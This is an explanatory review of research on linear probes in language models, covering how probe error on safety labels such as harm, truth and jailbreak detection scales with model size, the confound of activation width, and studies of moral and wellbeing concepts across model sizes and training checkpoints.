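A 7-billion-parameter model has an error floor of 0.098, which is 0.402 below chance. With 1,000 labels, 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65) = 0.562 of that distance remains, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.562 = 0.324. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the floor is 0.059 and the remaining share is 0.286, so the error is 0.185. The larger model's error is therefore 0.14 lower with 1,000 labels, but only 0.04 lower when labels are plentiful. When labels are scarce, most of its advantage comes from needing fewer of them.

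The law is only a rough guide to individual models, as the half-way points show:

| Qwen2.5 model | D₀ fitted to that model | D₀ from the law, B/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 4,900 |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 3B | 980 | 1,900 |
| 7B | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| 14B | 850 | 880 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 590 |
| 72B | 240 | 400 |

D₀ falls by a factor of 34 from the smallest model to the largest, while the law predicts a factor of 12. It also doesn't fall at every step, since the 7-billion-parameter model needs twice as many labels as the 3-billion one. The worked example is off for the same reason. The 72-billion model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, but the law predicts about 1,500. The 7-billion model needed 6,200 labels to reach 0.20, but the law predicts roughly 3,500. Across all 70 measurements, the law's predictions are typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

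The square root is the least certain part. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent for each model family instead of fixing it at 1/2, the values ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. For policy violation with Qwen2.5, the exponent was 0.12. A model ten times larger needs 68 per cent fewer labels to cover the same share of the distance if the exponent is 1/2, but only 24 per cent fewer if it is 0.12. Larger models generally need fewer labels, but how many fewer varies a great deal.

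The half-way point also depends on the probe. The last-token probe has far fewer weights to fit than the all-layer probe, and its half-way point for truth falls from about 1,800 labels on the smallest model to 15 on the largest. Its error falls more gradually, so its version of the law has one more constant. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe has lower error up to about 9,100 labels, after which the all-layer probe does better.

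### How much the family and the task matter

On truth judgement, error falls fastest in the Qwen3.5 family, by 24 per cent with each doubling of model size. The figure is 21 per cent for Gemma-4, 14 for Qwen2.5, 11 for OLMo-3 and 7 for Ministral-3. The last two figures are shaky because Wu and Wei had only two sizes of OLMo-3 and three of Ministral-3. When they refitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value means that in one pair the larger model had the higher error. Other comparisons of a probe on two sizes of a model are likely to be as noisy. The estimate settled only with about four sizes spanning a factor of ten.

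Models of the same size from different families also need different numbers of labels. At 8 billion parameters, the half-way point is about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. Under the square-root law, Qwen2.5 would have to be more than 70 times larger to make up that difference. The changes between those two generations of Qwen therefore made at least as much difference as a large increase in size. Later training also matters. On truth, the versions of Qwen2.5 trained as assistants had lower probe error than the base models at all seven sizes.

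The six tasks differ just as widely on Qwen2.5:

| Task | Error at 1B, from the law | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Labels for an error of 0.15, 7B | Labels for an error of 0.15, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.05 | 0.75 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Truth | 0.15 | 0.86 | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | 0.17 | 0.87 | 61,000 | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1,600 | 79 |
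| Policy violation | 0.13 | 0.89 | 11,000 | 2,800 |

Of the six tasks, general harm is the easiest for probes to read, and its error falls fastest with model size. Halving the error takes a model about five times larger for general harm and about 70 times larger for policy violation. On Gemma-4, error on policy violation hardly falls. The exponent is 0.04, so halving the error would take a model millions of times larger. Error still fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, with both kinds of probe.

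### Predicting the next larger model

A formula with several constants can fit past results without predicting new ones, so Wu and Wei fitted the laws on a family's smallest models and predicted the error of the next size up. With the most labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. These margins are easy to meet, since many of the errors are below 0.1 and neighbouring sizes often differ little. A fairer test is to compare the law with a simple guess that the next model will have the same error as the last one. The law came within 25 per cent of the true error in 72 per cent of cases, and the simple guess did so in 49 per cent.

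The law is more useful for predicting across larger gaps in model size. When Wu and Wei used only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the 32-billion and 72-billion ones, the law's predictions were within 0.02 in 68 per cent of cases, against 23 per cent for the simple guess. Predictions of a whole label curve are less accurate, with 47 per cent of points within 0.02 for the next model size up.

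A safety team could use the laws to decide whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei tested this on 45 choices in which the number of parameters multiplied by the number of labels was at least twice as large for one option as for the other. Using the laws identified the option with the smaller product in 73 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent for a rule of moving to a larger model once extra labels stop helping.

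### Is it only the width?

Some of the fall in error could come from the extra width of larger models rather than from clearer concepts. Each layer of Qwen2.5 outputs 896 activations per token in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Larger models also have more layers, so the all-layer probe grows from about 21,500 weights to about 655,000.

Extra dimensions make points easier to separate. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all in a line, a straight line can separate them by label however two labels are assigned. With four points it can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square share a label. In d dimensions, a linear probe can separate *any* labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, meaning with no special alignment such as three in a line. One of Wu and Wei's training sets has 3,162 labels. The last-token probe on the 72-billion-parameter model could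 fit that many random labels perfectly, but the one on the 0.5-billion-parameter model almost certainly couldn't.

Wu and Wei tested their probes on unseen examples, so this kind of memorising can't explain the falling error. A probe that has only fitted random labels will do no better than chance on new texts.

But a wider representation can also improve performance on unseen examples. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used untrained random numbers to turn ordinary word vectors into sentence vectors, then trained a simple classifier on them. As they raised the number of dimensions from 512 to 24,576, test performance usually rose, though it sometimes fell again at the top of the range. The extra dimensions were only more random combinations of the same word vectors, but they gave the classifier more features to use. They concluded that a fair baseline for a representation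 must have the same number of dimensions.

Wu and Wei did not probe untrained copies of their models or cut the activations down to a common width, and they write that they "ran no control tasks". Their data can't separate the two explanations statistically either, because width and parameter count rise together. Over all six tasks, width and parameter count predict the error of a left-out model about equally well, and width does slightly better on the truth task.

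The missing controls are familiar ones. Belinkov's survey notes that probes can decode a good deal of information even from random features, so learned features have to be judged against them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two controls, retraining its probes on shuffled labels and on activations randomly projected to 64 dimensions. Shuffled labels would add little here, since testing on unseen examples already controls for memorisation. Projecting every model's activations to the same number of dimensions would be more useful, although it would discard more of a wide model's activations than of a narrow one's. The cleanest comparison would use an untrained model of each size, to show how much of the fall in probe error comes from the shape of the network alone.

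Some evidence in the study suggests that width isn't the only factor. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen2.5 both have 5,120 activations per layer. On five of the six tasks, including general harm and policy violation, the 32-billion model needs fewer labels for every target error that Wu and Wei list. For example, it reaches an error of 0.05 on general harm with 2,300 labels instead of 5,500. Results on the sixth task, truth, are mixed. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model has a third more layers, and the all-layer probe reads them all.

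Error also falls while a single model trains. On truth, the last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B dropped from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The model's width didn't change, so the probe must have been reading something the model had learned. Probes on the first layer are close to chance at every model size, although that layer is as wide as the others. This third result is weak evidence about the effect of width, because the probes read a token that comes after the statement, and a single layer has had little chance to bring the statement's meaning to that token.

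Studies of other subjects support the same conclusion. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for facts about spelling, such as a word's most frequent letter. When they read the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with log model size (−0.05). When they asked the model about the letter and read the position just before its answer, the correlation was 0.72. Both probes read activations of the same width in any given model, so if width alone raised accuracy, both should have improved with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes on the Pythia family to recover which item had been linked in the prompt to the item in the question. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, then higher and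 about the same at every size from one billion up. A smooth power law for six safety tasks may therefore not hold for every concept.

So larger models probably represent these distinctions more clearly. But nobody has measured how much of the exponent of 0.22 comes from clearer concepts and how much from giving the probe more numbers as input, so we can't treat it as the rate at which a concept improves.

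### How close the labels come to a value

General harm and policy violation are the tasks closest to human values. General harm is the better candidate because its requests cover varied subjects, including counterfeiting, prejudice and cruelty to animals. In one test pair, the harmful request is for a story in which an owner starves a dog for soiling the floor, and the harmless request is for a story in which the owner works out why the dog does it. A probe that separates thousands of such pairs is detecting something broader than a single topic.

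A yes-or-no label still falls well short of a concept of harm, because it ignores who would be hurt, how badly and whether they agreed to the risk. A request for an insulting chant about liberal men gets the same label as a request for help with counterfeiting. A model whose concept of harm matched ours would place the two far apart, but the probe's error does not measure whether it does.

The labels also depend on how the pairs were written. Claude wrote both requests in each pair, and the one it wrote to be harmful is labelled harmful. When a model checked the requests one at a time, it disagreed with the label in 5.26 per cent of pairs, mostly because the "harmful" request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs. If the probe could not tell such requests from harmless ones, they would add about 0.026 to its error. But the size law gives an error of about 0.01 for the 72-billion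 model, so the probe must be separating most of them. It may be detecting mild harm that the checker let pass, or traces of how Claude writes when asked for a harmful request.

We have some reason to suspect such traces. Wu and Wei rewrote many pairs to balance the vocabulary, but pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 7,377. That difference is just over 1 per cent of all pairs, so this word alone can't explain much, but subtler habits of style are harder to count. When Acharya and colleagues balanced word length in a letter-counting task, two other shortcuts still revealed many of the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore recommends a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. Larger models are presumably better at detecting both style and harm, so either could account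 for part of the steep fall in error on the harmful-request task.

Policy violation avoids that problem because only the rule changes within a pair. But a probe may not need any concept of harm to solve this task. In one example, a user asks how to hack an ex-partner's account, and the reply breaks a rule about cybercrime but not one about physical harm. Matching the reply's topic to the rule's is enough to get this pair right. The data also leave out many cases where people disagree. Where several annotators had voted, Wu and Wei used a rule only if a majority said the content broke it or nobody did.

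A more direct test would use sentences about people being hurt or treated unfairly, like Reblitz-Richardson's, but his 64 sentences per concept are too few to trace a curve like the ones above. The power laws therefore describe safety labels, and it is still unknown whether probe error for fairness or wellbeing follows them.

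## Moral and wellbeing concepts in small and large models

Several smaller studies have looked for wellbeing, fairness and other moral concepts in models of different sizes. The earliest tested whether a model's activations separate pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones.

### Ranking pleasant and unpleasant experiences

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short texts with human moral judgements. Its five parts cover justice, duty, virtue, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. For the utilitarianism part, paid workers wrote about 23,000 pairs of scenarios and judged, from the viewpoint of a typical American, which scenario in each pair would be more pleasant for the person in it. In one pair, the person eats either an apple that looked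 sweet but was sour or a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. A second group of workers ranked the pairs again, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed pairs that caused substantial disagreement.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked whether models pick up this ranking without training on it. They fed each scenario to a model and took the last layer's embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole text. They ran PCA on the embeddings and kept only the first component. To compare two scenarios, they subtracted one's position along this component from the other's. They used the labels only to decide which end of the component counted as pleasant and where to put the threshold.

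With text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model based on GPT-3, this method ranked 73.9 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues had reached 74.6 per cent with BERT-large, an older model from Google, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the labelled pairs. The table lists both results with others on the same task. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the pairs in the hard test set to be difficult to solve from superficial cues.

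| Method | Use of the labels | Test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Averaged word vectors | Training | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| First component, text-embedding-ada-002 | Sign and threshold | 73.9% | – |
| BERT-large | Fine-tuning | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| 300 components, best result | Fitting 300 weights | 81.8% | – |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 67.4% |

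BERT-large is a weak baseline. Averaging word vectors, which ignores word order, comes within seven points of it on the ordinary test, and on the hard test BERT-large does no better than guessing. So the first component does carry information about pleasantness, but much of that information could come from individual words such as "cancer" or "tasty". The 73.9 per cent is also one of the best results from 14 models, five prompts and two ways of comparing scenarios. The first component's average score over prompts and model sizes was between 53 and 63 per cent, depending on the model family.

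### One component or three hundred

Freire and colleagues then compared model sizes within four model families. They left text-embedding-ada-002 out of this comparison, so their best-known number is not evidence about scale. Accuracy never fell as models grew when 300 components were used, but it sometimes fell with one component, most clearly for Microsoft's DeBERTa models.

A logistic regression on 300 components computes a single weighted sum, so it still finds one direction. Its use of 300 components therefore doesn't show that larger models spread wellbeing over 300 directions. The extra components only allow a wider choice of direction. With a single component, PCA fixes the direction, which may track the scenarios' topic or length, as it tracked topic in the toy example. The two results are compatible because a larger model can contain more information about pleasantness while something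 else varies more in its activations.

The fall for DeBERTa is weak evidence because its first component averaged only about 53 per cent, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Freire and colleagues put more trust in the trend with 300 components because it varied less between prompts. That trend also avoids part of the width problem, because the classifier has 300 inputs whatever the model's size.

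*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied Sofroniew and colleagues' method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, computed a vector for each emotion and ran PCA on the vectors. In the base models, the first principal component's share of the variation fell from 31.6 per cent in the smallest model to 26.7 per cent in the largest. Its correlation with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72. A simple classifier also picked the right emotion for a new story about equally well at every size.

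In this family, PCA still finds the pleasantness direction as the models get larger, but the direction accounts for less of what they represent about emotions. Hollowell had predicted the opposite. Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch, so size is not the only difference between them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar pleasantness direction in two open models, with correlations that peaked between 0.72 and 0.83.

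Individual words also contribute a good deal to these correlations. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the list of numbers that each model looks up for a token before any layer runs, and their first component already correlated with the human ratings at about 0.5 in all three sizes. The layers add to this, but an understanding of the story doesn't account for all of a 0.7 correlation in the middle of a network.

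The closest thing to a size comparison for suffering is a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, which Hollowell summarises. They extracted a pain direction from each of 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and used it to separate painful sentences from matched controls. AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 across the models, and the direction worked about as well in the largest models as in the smallest.

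### Is pleasantness a human value?

A ranking of pleasantness leaves out most of what people care about. Someone may prefer a gruelling year of marathon training to a comfortable year on the sofa, but the dataset cannot record that the less pleasant year was the better choice. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately chose clear-cut scenarios over dilemmas, so a model can do well without representing any of the conflicts that make wellbeing a hard subject.

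In their own analysis, they fine-tuned another model, RoBERTa-large, to assign a number to each scenario, and it ranked 79.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly. But it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. A direction that usually orders everyday pairs correctly may therefore be useless, or even dangerous, if an AI tries to maximise it.

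Freire and colleagues concede much of this. They say the dataset gives a narrow, crowdsourced view of ethics that reduces wellbeing to one number, ignores long-term effects and reflects mostly American judgements. They say their scaling trend depends on the prompt and the model family. Still, almost any account of wellbeing includes pleasure and pain. It would be surprising if a model had a rich concept of wellbeing but couldn't rank eating a sour apple above swallowing detergent, so failing this test would have been more informative than passing it is.

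Current models no longer fail the ETHICS benchmark. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and Freire and colleagues give its accuracy as 88 per cent. Rodionov and colleagues concluded that working with common human values "is not the hard problem for AI ethics". However, they studied the model's answers, which they improved by adding similar labelled examples to the prompt. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also studied answers and found that moral judgement improves slowly with model size, with a power-law exponent of 0.10. Neither study shows how easily a probe could find the concept behind the answers.

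### Moral Foundations Theory

To look for more than one moral concept, researchers need a list. Most of them use Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues. The theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on a small set of innate concerns:

- **Care/harm:** concern about suffering and cruelty.
- **Fairness/cheating:** concern about justice, rights and exploitation.
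- **Loyalty/betrayal:** concern for one's group, family or country.
- **Authority/subversion:** respect for legitimate leaders and traditions.
- **Sanctity/degradation:** concern about purity, and disgust at contamination or depravity.
- **Liberty/oppression:** resistance to domination, which the theory's proponents added later.

The theory also divides the foundations into two groups. The individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) protect individuals, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) hold groups together. If a model's concepts have the same structure, the care direction should lie closer to the fairness direction than to the loyalty direction.

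Psychologists disagree about much of moral foundations theory. The rival theory of dyadic morality reduces moral judgement to a single dimension, perceived harm. Some cross-cultural surveys support dividing the foundations into two groups, but others find that the foundations relate to one another differently across societies. If a model doesn't reproduce the two groups, the reason may be that moral foundations theory is wrong. It is useful for probing mainly because it gives researchers several distinct concepts and ready-made example sentences.

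### The angles between moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson's six probes, one per foundation, each reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B. But he tested each probe on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent. Because a larger model could hardly score higher, he compared the probe directions instead.

He measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the model had only a general detector of moral content, all six probes would find it and the cosines would be close to 1. If the model represented the foundations as unrelated subjects, the cosines would be close to 0, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the foundations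 are distinct but have something in common.

The contrast between moral and neutral sentences might have produced this overlap by itself. To check, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way for non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013 when he matched each sentence with its own neutral counterpart. It rose to 0.53 when he contrasted all six concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences, because the six directions then pointed away from the same set.

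The shared part may still reflect emotion rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are emotionally charged and five of the six comparison concepts are not. Six probes for different emotions, built with the same matched twins, might overlap just as much. Reblitz-Richardson says this control is missing.

He also reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions in every layer. This rules out a single moral detector but is not evidence of rich structure. The calculation subtracts the average of the six directions, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also fill all five.

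His test for the theory's two groups could not have succeeded either. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted split had fitted best, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, above the usual limit of one in twenty. In OLMo-2 1B, the predicted split never ranked better than fourth. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

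### From one billion parameters to seven

The angles hardly change with model size. At the same relative depth, the average cosine was 0.262 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.240 in the 7-billion one. The directions were also no easier to estimate reliably in the larger model. In Reblitz-Richardson's resampling check, a direction counted as stable if its resampled versions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. In the 7-billion model, 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer were stable, and fairness was stable in only 7 of 32 layers. This is probably because he had only 32 training pairs per foundation, and the probe on the larger model has twice as many weights to fit.

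The directions also depend on which sentences he used, because there were so few. He computed a second set for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes, this time using differences in means. The cosine between the two versions was 0.19 for care and only 0.07 for authority. Both figures are well above chance, but directions for different foundations within his own dataset had an average cosine of 0.41 by a similar calculation. The care and authority directions were therefore less similar across datasets than directions for different foundations were, on average, within his own. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction, and a larger sample would probably bring the two versions closer together. Until someone collects one, it is premature to treat any one direction as the care direction in these models.

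The larger model did better on one measure, robustness to noise. On average, noise had to reach 10.6 before its probes' accuracy fell below 60 per cent, compared with 5.0 for the smaller model. Reblitz-Richardson calls this a clean effect of scale, but he tested noise only up to 10 in the 1-billion-parameter model, which capped its average, and went higher in the 7-billion-parameter one. He also compared raw noise levels, and the same amount of noise matters less when the activations are larger. In a different comparison, most of the gap disappeared once he scaled the noise to the activations.

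Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas, where two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. He wrote seed examples and had Claude generate 20 scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. He then trained a probe for each pair to separate its dilemmas from matched neutral text. The best layers averaged 94.2 per cent accuracy, though each probe was tested on only about four pairs of dilemmas and neutral texts.

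If the model represented a dilemma as a combination of the two moral foundations in conflict, the direction for care against authority should lie in the plane that contains the care and authority directions. On average, that plane accounted for 11.8 per cent of the dilemma direction in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.4 per cent for planes of two unrelated foundations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 9.0 and 3.2 per cent. In both models, the matching foundations explain more of the dilemma direction than unrelated ones do, but still only a small part. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents moral tension itself. He also suggests, at least as plausibly, that much of the difference may be in style, because the dilemmas are brief stories and the single-foundation examples are plain statements.

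### Moral foundations in Reddit posts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses larger models and a harder test. Its 14 models are the base and assistant versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers expanded a published set of vignettes to about 200 for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. They added a similar number about breaches of social convention, which are odd but not immoral. To find a direction for each foundation, they took the model's average activations on that foundation's vignettes and subtracted its average on the others. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation scored higher along the direction than non-moral posts.

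The probes did better than guessing in all seven base models, but not by much. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average AUROC of 0.66 (a probe error of 0.34). The median error across the base models was 0.39 for authority, the easiest foundation, and 0.44 for loyalty, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even these figures overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same posts. The near-perfect scores in OLMo-2 came from test sentences written in the same style as the training sentences.

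Larger models did not consistently do better. Separation hardly changed between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, though the direction pointed the wrong way in 25 per cent of layers in the larger base model, compared with 33 per cent in the smaller one. In Qwen2.5, the 14-billion and 32-billion models had weaker separation than the 7-billion one, and their directions reversed more often.

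Wu and Wei found that probe error on safety labels fell with model size in this same Qwen2.5 family. If moral foundations followed Wu and Wei's scaling law for truth, an error of 0.40 in an 8-billion-parameter model would fall to about 0.25 at 70 billion, a drop that would be easy to see. But Wu and Wei trained on as many as a million examples and tested on similar text, whereas these directions come from a few hundred vignettes and are applied to Reddit posts. Larger Qwen models may represent the foundations less clearly, or directions learned from vignettes may transfer less well to Reddit posts, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

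The theory's two groups didn't appear here either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models, which doesn't fit well with the OLMo-2 result, where it was paired with care.

### Harmful claims without labels

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) report the most striking difference between small and large models. They tested 16 models, ranging from 110 million to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of claims such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

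Their probe learns without labels. It reads each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and gives the two versions scores p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Sadiekh and colleagues then checked how well the scores separated harmful claims from harmless ones.

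Probe accuracy reached 75 per cent in 28 per cent of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6 per cent of layers in smaller models. The larger models' probes also responded to meaning and not just to sentence form. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed Sadiekh and colleagues' measures of consistency between opposite claims far more than rewording the claims did.

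Size is only one possible reason for the gap. All seven large models are versions of Llama 3 or Gemma. The nine small ones, which include GPT-2, DeBERTa and models built from BERT, are mostly older and often have a different architecture. Some models in both groups had also been trained to follow instructions or detect hate speech, which improved the results. Comparing several sizes within one family would separate these causes.

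It is also unclear whether the probe finds a concept of harm. It looks for a direction that consistently separates "Yes" from "No", which is closer to what the model treats as true. Prejudiced claims are usually false as well as harmful, so a model could pass without a concept of harm, for example by representing that women are effective leaders.

### Up to 70 billion parameters

The largest model tested for moral concepts in these studies is Llama-3.1-70B, and the largest tested for pain has 72 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model represents the difference between moral and neutral sentences clearly enough for a probe to learn it from 64 examples. Nobody has shown a consistent gain above that size.

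This does not rule out a gain. Reblitz-Richardson tested his probes on 16 sentences, so accuracy moves in steps of six percentage points. That is too coarse to detect a fall in error from 5 to 3.5 per cent, roughly what Wu and Wei's truth law would predict between his two models. Accuracy on the Reddit test has plenty of room to improve, but the test covers only two sizes of Llama and three of Qwen2.5, fewer than Wu and Wei needed for a stable estimate.

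## When moral concepts appear during training

The other way to scale a model is to train it on more text. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on each copy and see when a concept becomes readable. All the copies have the same width, and the one saved before training starts is the untrained baseline that Wu and Wei lacked. Because the model's size is fixed, compute rises in proportion to the number of training tokens, so comparing checkpoints can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of more text.

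### Saturation after 8 billion tokens

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps over its first 36,000 training steps. Each step updated the model's parameters once, using about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints cover about 76 billion tokens of training. At every layer, he trained a probe to separate morally charged sentences from neutral ones, using 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", spread evenly over the six moral foundations.

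Averaged over the 16 layers, the probes were 59 per cent accurate on the untrained model, 94 per cent at step 4,000 and 95 per cent at step 36,000. They had almost stopped improving by step 4,000, when the model had seen about 8 billion of its roughly 2.2 trillion training tokens, or 0.4 per cent. The angles between the six moral directions settled nearly as early. In his later study, Reblitz-Richardson found that the average cosine between the directions rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell gradually to 0.29.

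*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older study of a larger model, found a similar curve. It probed 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model for reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. Accuracy rose early in pre-training and then fluctuated, and the middle layers gave the best results. Not all five properties are values. The fairness data test whether a sentence repeats a stereotype, and the robustness probe only has to detect that someone has changed the case of a few letters.

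Qian and colleagues also checked whether a truthfulness direction from the checkpoint halfway through training still worked at the end. They added it to the activations of a chat model built from the final checkpoint, and the share of truthful answers on a standard test rose from 39 to 73 per cent. A direction taken from the chat model itself raised it to 70 per cent. At least for truthfulness, the halfway checkpoint already had a direction that worked as well as the later one.

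A model can keep learning about a subject after a probe's accuracy levels off. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes levelled off early largely because his test was easy. On Wu and Wei's harder truth test, probe error was still falling late in pre-training.

### Words first, context later

A classifier that only counts words, without using a language model, reaches 86 per cent accuracy on the betrayed-or-greeted pairs. Words like "betrayed" appear on only one side of the pairs, so the probe needs little more than activations that differ between such words and neutral ones. The early result therefore shows that the model distinguishes morally loaded words from others early in training, but it is weak evidence that the model can judge an act.

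To test for more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson built 200 harder pairs, which he calls compositional because the moral difference comes from how the words combine. One pair contrasts "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" with the same sentence using "humiliate" instead of "protect". Both sentences contain "lied", so a detector of wrongdoing words gives them the same score. A word counter can learn from other pairs that "humiliate" goes with the bad label, but this doesn't help with a pair where the contrasting words are "hungry" and "wealthy". To classify unfamiliar pairs correctly, a probe must detect something the good versions share regardless of wording.

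He compared these pairs with three easier or unrelated tests. The table gives the step at which average accuracy across the layers first reached 70 per cent.

| Test | What differs within a pair | Word counts alone | Step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
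| Moral context | lied to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Moral context became readable about 4,000 steps, or 8 billion tokens, after moral words. The gap is uncertain, because the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson divided the pairs into training and test sets. The order also exactly matches the order in which word counts do well. He notes this and concludes that timing alone can't show that the model combines words into a moral judgement.

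His better evidence comes from testing a probe on a type of pair left out of its training. The 200 pairs fall into four sets of 50, which vary the motive for an act, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. He trained the probe on three sets and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its deciding words with the others. On the finished model, the probe averaged 85 per cent and scored at least 80 on every set. A word counter trained and tested the same way averaged 60. The probe's score on held-out sets rose from 55 per cent in the untrained model to 67 at step 2,000 and 78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82 from step 9,000. By this measure too, the model had learned most of the distinction within the first 1 per cent of its training.

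The held-out test rules out a probe that has merely memorised words, but the probe could still be detecting how pleasant the changed word is. "Protect", "welcome" and "safe" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "unwelcome" and "hurt", and a language model, unlike a word counter, represents these words as related. The target set is the best evidence against this explanation. In its good version, a man gives his last loaf to the hungry stranger, even though "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy".

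Another possibility is that the probe detects odd sentences. People rarely give their last loaf to a wealthy stranger, and hardly anyone would write that a man kept a secret "to keep his sister hurt". A language model's activations reflect how well each word fits what came before, so a probe that detects only oddness could succeed on all four sets. A good control would be equally odd sentences with no moral content.

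### Measuring fragility

Once accuracy levels off, a different measure might show whether the concept is still becoming clearer. Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility. He trains a probe on normal activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and finds the smallest amount of noise that makes the probe fail:

σ* = min {σ ∈ S : A(h + ε) < 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here h is the activations at one layer, and A is the probe's accuracy on the test sentences. The noise ε is a separate random number for each activation, with standard deviation σ. S is the list of noise levels tested: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, which he later extended to 30 and 100. σ* is the critical noise. A low value means the probe is fragile, because the two classes lie close to the boundary or the concept depends on only a few activations.

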